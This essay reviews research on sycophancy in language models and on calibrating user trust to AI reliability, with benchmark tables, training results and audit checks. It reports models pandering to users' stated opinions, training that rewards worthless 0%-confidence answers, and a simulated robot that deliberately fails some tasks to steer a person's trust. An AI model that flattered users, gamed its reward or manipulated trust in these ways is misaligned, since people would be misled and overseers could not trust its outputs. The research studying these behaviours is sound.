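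*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how much a user's opinion of a claim shifts a model's, using 349 claims and about 11,000 prompts. The prompts for each claim ranged from sceptical to convinced, and a filter removed any that introduced new evidence. Other models estimated how likely the writer of each prompt and each response seemed to think the claim was. The score is the slope of the response's log odds against the prompt's, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference, and a score of 100 means the model's log odds shift as much as the user's.

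The table gives the scores of six leading models in August 2026. "Instructions" are prompts that assign a task and take the claim for granted.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

One user might seem 20% sure of a claim and another 80% sure. If both discuss it with GLM-5.2, a score of 28 would mean that the model's answers express about 40% confidence to the first user and 60% to the second. With instructions, the answers would express about 27% and 73%.

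Accepting a premise is often harmless, for example when a user wants talking points for a school debate. Botas and colleagues therefore counted only instructions where the truth mattered, such as a doctor's request for a report justifying a patient's discharge. A model can do such a task and still correct the premise. When asked to write a sign containing an exaggerated health claim, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected figure, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggeration.

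The rankings hardly changed when Botas and colleagues used different judges, but the scores are less stable. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by one model than on those written by another. A developer can use the score to compare models, but whether a model meets a fixed limit such as "below 10" would depend on which model wrote the prompts.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) uses a simpler test that presents a model with both sides of a question. In separate conversations, a user told Llama-3-8B that cats are better than dogs, or that dogs are better than cats, and asked whether it agreed. On seven of 25 topics, including this one, it agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. The test can also show that a model's agreement is not sycophantic. Llama agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but usually disagreed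 with the reverse, so it was expressing a stable preference.

This suits matters of taste, where there is no evidence for agreement to match, and contested moral questions, where developers can require consistency without choosing a side. The Pander Score detects smaller shifts because it uses degrees of support instead of yes-or-no answers, but it depends on how other models interpret the text. Agreeing with both a cat lover and a dog lover may also be ordinary politeness, particularly since Buchan's prompt asked the model to act like a friend having a casual chat.

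A model with fixed opinions passes both tests, however wrong or unreasonable those opinions are. Botas and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their score. Adding a test that varies the evidence while keeping the user's opinion the same would fix it. By Bayes' rule, the change in a model's log odds should equal the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the slope of the change against that logarithm should be 1. The slope against the user's opinion should be close to 0, or slightly higher if users' opinions are informative. A model with fixed opinions would have a slope of 0 in both cases, so it would fail the new test.

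Buchan's test also exposed a side effect of steering. Adding a pattern that represents disagreement reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% in one analysis and 20% in another. Testing only false statements would not have revealed this drop, because the model already rejected them almost every time.

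### Training a model to be selective

The obvious remedy is to train a model on both kinds of case, to teach it to keep right answers under pressure and correct wrong ones when it sees evidence. Ma and colleagues tried this with their four models and four datasets. In 10 of the 16 combinations, the model yielded less often and corrected itself more often for at least one version of the note. Llama-3.1 had the best result, on the questions about little-known people and things, where yielding fell by 46.9 percentage points and correction rose by 13.5 to 20.1 points. Qwen3-8B improved in both respects on only one dataset, by less than two points.

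Beigi and colleagues trained models to reason about a user's claim before accepting or rejecting it. Their method, SMART, explores many lines of reasoning for each question and rewards steps that reduce the model's uncertainty about the right answer. SMART raised the three models' accuracy when users challenged right answers from 12–18% to 50–60%, close to their accuracy without a challenge. The models also accepted 64.8–79.6% of valid corrections, far more than the models fine-tuned to disagree. Models rewarded only for correct final answers accepted fewer, 35.9–50.2%.

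These are the best results for selectivity, but they come from models with about 7 billion parameters and carried over poorly to new kinds of pressure. LLaMA2's accuracy was only 32 to 35% when Beigi and colleagues trained it on users who challenge a right answer and tested it on users who put a mistake into the question, or the reverse.

Reasoning may help because it lets the model find its own evidence. Even when a user's suggestion is weak evidence by itself, thinking it through can lead the model to a proof or a counterexample. This works for mathematics and for facts the model already knows, but it is less useful for news that appeared after its training.

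Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama to give the probabilities implied by its own numbers, regardless of who expressed an opinion. Fine-tuning the model on its 600 most coherent answers reduced the extra effect of the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12, but raised the effect of a stranger's opinion from about zero to 0.66. The model mostly stopped favouring users by becoming more suggestible to everyone. Using DPO to reward the more coherent of two answers reduced the user's extra effect to 0.41 and raised the effect of a stranger's opinion to 0.29. Both methods made the model more coherent, but neither taught it to ignore uninformative opinions.

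More precise steering might eventually help. Buchan found that Llama's internal activity differs between sycophantic agreement and agreement with facts, although the steering pattern affected both. Ma and colleagues tried separating the patterns for yielding and for updating before steering. This made the models modestly more selective on one dataset, and the gain varied by model.

### Evidence of middling strength

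Most people would agree that a model should reject a plainly false, unsupported claim and accept a correction from a reliable reference work. Shapira and colleagues leave open what it should do in cases between these, such as when a user sounds confident or claims to be an expert.

Bayes' rule would tell us how much an assistant should lower its confidence when a user disagrees, if anyone knew the likelihood ratios. Suppose a user says she is a nurse and disputes an assistant's answer to a yes-or-no question about a drug. Suppose also that nurses are right about such questions 90% of the time, other users are right 60% of the time, and 80% of people who say they are nurses really are. People who say they are nurses are then right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 84/16 = 5.25. An assistant that was 80% sure of its answer should lower its confidence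 to 43% and change its answer. If only 40% of people who say they are nurses really are, the ratio is about 2.6, and the assistant should lower its confidence to 61% and keep its answer.

All these figures are invented, and a developer would struggle to measure the real ones. The share of honest claims may also fall once people learn that claiming to be a nurse makes an assistant more agreeable. It is just as hard to measure how much a user's confidence should count. "I'm certain" is evidence only to the extent that users who say it are right more often than users who don't, and this probably varies by subject.

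An assistant can avoid some of the difficulty by stating a probability. If it starts at 80%, an error in the likelihood ratio might make it drop to 61% instead of 43%. That is a smaller mistake than saying "I stand by my answer" instead of "You're right, I was wrong". Such errors therefore matter less when the target is for stated probabilities than when it is for yes-or-no agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that the right weight for such signals also depends on what is at stake. The stakes should affect what the assistant recommends but not the probability it assigns to an answer, as with the walker and the mushroom. If the nurse and the assistant disagree about a dangerous dose, the assistant can urge her to check with a pharmacist and still tell her which answer it thinks is more likely.

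## Checking that a match was reached in the right way

Suppose a system is right in 80% of its disagreements with users over yes-or-no questions, and users follow it in a random 60% of them. A developer who adopts the crude target that reliance should equal reliability can close the gap of 20 percentage points either by getting users to follow the system more often or by making the system less reliable.

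| | System is right | Users follow it | Gap | Users' final answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 56% |
| Users rely more | 80% | 80% | 0 | 68% |
| The system gets worse | 60% | 60% | 0 | 52% |

Both changes close the gap, but only the first helps users. The threshold rule for reliance has the same weakness. If users ignore this system completely, they break the rule, and the developer could make them comply by lowering the system's reliability in disagreements below 50%.

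Few developers would deliberately sabotage a system, but training favours whatever earns the highest reward, as with the models that learned to give worthless answers with 0% confidence. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a similar problem in fairness research, called levelling down, in which methods reduce the difference in performance between groups partly by making the system worse for the group it serves best. If a test finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, missing more cancers in the first group would close the gap without helping anyone in the second.

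### Protecting the referent

The simplest protection is to keep the system unchanged while trying to change how people use it. But users then have to wait for improvements, and the results may not apply to the next version.

A developer can also set a minimum for the referent. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates for fairness, so that every group has to reach an acceptable level of performance. But a minimum still allows the referent to fall to that level. If the developer requires a reliability of at least 75%, the reliability of the system in the table could still fall from 80% to 75%, which would close a quarter of the gap.

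The third option is to reward the referent separately, so that making the system worse loses more reward than it gains. Someone then has to decide how to weight the rewards. Yu and colleagues, who train models to give consistent answers when they are right, found that their calibration reward could favour varied but mostly wrong answers early in training. They therefore add a reward for correctness, and give calibration less weight than correctness at first and more later.

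The two rewards can also conflict. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves this for an overconfident model whose right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Training that makes right answers more common also raises the model's average confidence, while better calibration requires lower confidence. The paper therefore proposes separating the two objectives.

Measuring the quality of decisions helps to show which of the two quantities changed. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an assistant that adapted its behaviour to each user's level of trust reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance, and users' decisions became more accurate. Making the assistant worse is unlikely to have improved their accuracy. However, the experiment let the assistant observe users' trust, which real assistants often can't do.

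### Changing how the referent looks

People infer a system's reliability from what they see it do, so a system can change their trust by changing what they see.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, simulated a robot that clears a table while a person watches and can step in. The robot would drop the wine glass 90% of the time. It first reached for a can of fish. If the person let it continue, the robot inferred that their trust was high and deliberately failed to pick up some plastic bottles, to make the person more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. This plan's average reward was −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust.

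The simulated person ends up with a more suitable level of trust in the robot for the glass, but trusts it too little with the bottles, which it could have handled. Chen and colleagues' robot can't speak, whereas one that could might warn the person about the glass. The researchers based the simulated person on data from 222 real people, but did not test the deliberate failures on anyone.

### Examples chosen to fit a hypothesis

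An assistant can also distort how strong the evidence for a claim looks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can mislead even a user who updates her beliefs correctly on everything she sees.

In their model, a user has initial data d₀ and assigns each hypothesis h a probability p(h|d₀). She picks a hypothesis h* according to these probabilities and tells a chatbot about it. An impartial chatbot replies with an example from the real world, regardless of what she believes. A sycophantic one replies with an example drawn from p(d|h*), the distribution of examples she would see if her hypothesis were true. She mistakes this for an impartial example and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

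Suppose a bag contains either 80% red chips or 80% blue chips, and users consider both equally likely. Half of them guess red and half guess blue. The chatbot then reports to each user a draw from the kind of bag she guessed. A chip of the guessed colour makes her 80% sure of her guess, and a chip of the other colour makes her 20% sure. Her confidence in her guess rises on average from 50% to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. After ten draws, typically eight of the guessed colour and two of the other, she is more than 99.9% sure.

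But half of the users guessed wrong, and they are just as sure as the others, so the average probability that users assign to the right bag is still 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, the average probability users assign to each hypothesis is the same after the chatbot's examples as before. With impartial draws, the average probability of the right bag would have risen to 68% after one draw and continued to rise.

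Each user's confidence matches the strength the examples would have had if the chatbot had been impartial. A red chip would have had a likelihood ratio of 4 in that case, but its real ratio is 1 because the chatbot was equally likely to report it whatever was in the bag.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 presented the later sequences, with different instructions for different groups.

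| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess but fit the rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit both the person's guess and the rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A person who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8, 10, 12 from the chatbot that fitted guesses and 2, 8, 14 from the one that contradicted them. Without instructions on how to choose, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as the chatbot that fitted guesses. (A fifth version, which praised people's thinking, had a discovery rate of 11.8%.)

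The effect on confidence is clearer than the effect on discovery. The researchers predicted a difference in discovery between sequences that fitted people's guesses and sequences that contradicted them, but the difference they found could be due to chance. The much larger difference between random sequences and GPT-5.1's own choices is statistically significant, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. The puzzle was also abstract, and people may respond differently when an assistant discusses their politics or health.

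Requiring an assistant to state only facts doesn't solve the problem. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a chatbot that finds two facts each round and mentions one. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the truth. If a user expresses the false view, an impartial chatbot mentions a fact supporting it 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever either fact supports it, which is 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time.

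Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. This happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic and could invent facts. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made it rarer, as did having the user allow for sycophancy, but neither eliminated it. When users allowed for sycophancy, the truthful chatbot misled them more often than the one that invented facts, probably because its bias was harder to detect. The simulations show that perfect reasoning isn't a complete defence, but their settings are arbitrary, so they don't measure how often real people are misled.

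### Matches that fail within groups

A match can also hold for a whole set of cases because opposite errors cancel out. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined Qwen3-8B's answers about computer security. The table covers the answers that a separate predictor gave 70 to 80% confidence.

| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
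|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| All other answers | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Both groups together | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The overall gap is less than two points. But a user who accepts anything above 70% would be wrong half the time in one group, and a user who checks anything below 80% would waste most of her effort in the other.

Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups can overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it as a standard of fairness. Roughly, for every group S and every stated probability v, it requires

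|v − average true probability among members of S given v| ≤ α,

where α is the tolerance. One of their examples is a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that number is the community's average, the lender is perfectly calibrated for the community but still turns away members who would repay. Multicalibration would also require calibration among the qualified members, provided the collection includes them as a group.

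The collection can't include every possible group. After the outcomes are known, an auditor can always find people who did better than predicted, if only because they were lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only groups that a reasonably simple calculation could have picked out from the data beforehand, such as people who share four stated attributes. More groups and smaller tolerances require more data. In their simplest bound, which they later improve, halving the tolerance α multiplies the number of examples needed by 64.

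One way to achieve multicalibration is to find the combination of group and stated confidence that contributes most to the error, replace that confidence with the group's actual accuracy, and repeat until every gap is small enough. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of cases it affects times the squared gap. For the answers about computer security, correcting both groups would lower the score from about 0.19 to 0.15. This procedure changes only the stated confidence, so it can't close the gap by making the answers worse.

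Fedorova and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B on four sets of questions. They based the groups on both the topic and features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. This lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15% compared with using topics alone, while calibration within topics stayed about the same.

The method has been slow to spread in industry. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, attribute this to the need to specify groups by hand, the difficulty of handling large datasets, and possible harm to other measures of performance. They propose an algorithm designed to avoid these problems. With any method, an auditor who tests 100 groups at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms if the system is perfectly calibrated in all of them.

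### When the referent moves

An update can break a match even if it makes the system more accurate. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Accepting a right judgement earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Players could instead pay for a perfect answer, which earned nothing overall. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and players could learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

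Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players did better with the update than without it if it introduced no new kinds of error, but worse if it did.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a player knows exactly which 20 of 100 objects the old Marvin gets wrong, and accepts its judgement on the other 80. She earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. The new Marvin gets only 15 wrong, but all of them are among the 80 she trusts. If she still accepts its judgement on those 80, she earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. Her rate of reliance is still 80% and Marvin's reliability is 85%, so comparing the two overall rates would reveal almost nothing of this loss.

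Bansal and colleagues also measured the share of an old model's correct answers that the new model still gets right. When they retrained models for three real tasks on more data, this share was between 40% and 76%, although the new models performed better overall. Penalising new errors during training raised the share, at first with little loss of performance.

Users may not adjust their trust on their own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often maintained their trust in a system after an update made it worse. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a model that consistently argued for false positions persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answers. The figure fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when people were already very confident and had feedback on the model's failures.

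Even without an update to the system, users' reliance on it can change its reliability by changing the mix of questions they ask. Suppose users bring an assistant only simple questions, which it usually gets right, and come to trust it accordingly. Because they trust it, they start to bring hard questions too, which it often gets wrong. Their trust was accurate at first, but acting on it made it too high.

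### When a match has little value

A match prevents the harm that comes from misjudging a system, but people can still be harmed because the system is bad. For example, a nurse who speaks a little Portuguese might correctly ignore a translation app that is usually wrong when it disagrees with her, but her patient still needs a good interpreter. Similarly, Iraqis' mistrust of their government may be warranted, but it doesn't give them a better government.

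In medicine, a prediction can even be accurate because acting on it harmed patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with late-stage cancer, then decides to reserve it for those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, even though such tumours respond better to it.

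Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with treatment and 20% without. After the hospital adopts the model, it stops treating fast-growing tumours, and survival in that group falls to 20%. The model now discriminates better than before, because the groups are 50 points apart instead of 30. Its prediction of 40% for fast-growing tumours has become too high. A developer could restore calibration by changing it to 20%, but the hospital would still be withholding treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

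Conversely, a useful model can look badly calibrated. If a model correctly warns that some patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack, and doctors respond with a drug that halves the risk, only 15% will have one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in a simple setting, where doctors had previously treated everyone or no one, a model that is calibrated both before and after its adoption has made no difference to outcomes. Either the model didn't change who was treated, or it did so only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Rain forecasts don't have this problem, because how people respond to them doesn't affect whether it rains.

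Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly selected caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it.

### An audit

These checks start with the referent, because an error there would undermine the others.

| Check | Observation that reveals a fault |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the construct and the referent separately with their starting values. | The gap narrowed because the referent got worse. |
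| 2. Estimate the referent again on cases that the developer did not choose. | The new estimate differs from the old one by more than sampling error can explain. |
| 3. Ask an assistant the same question as users with opposite beliefs. | It gives each user mainly the facts that support that user's belief. |
| 4. Measure discrimination. | The construct hardly changes when the referent does, as with a base-rate forecaster. |
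| 5. Measure the gap within groups named in advance. | A group's gap exceeds the tolerance, and does so again on fresh data. |
| 6. Remove one suspected source of error, such as the user's opinion. | The gap grows, which suggests that two errors were compensating for each other. |
| 7. Repeat the checks after each update, and whenever users bring different cases. | The system now fails on cases it used to get right, and people still rely on it for them. |
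| 8. Randomly give some people the system and compare outcomes. | People with the system do no better than people without it. |
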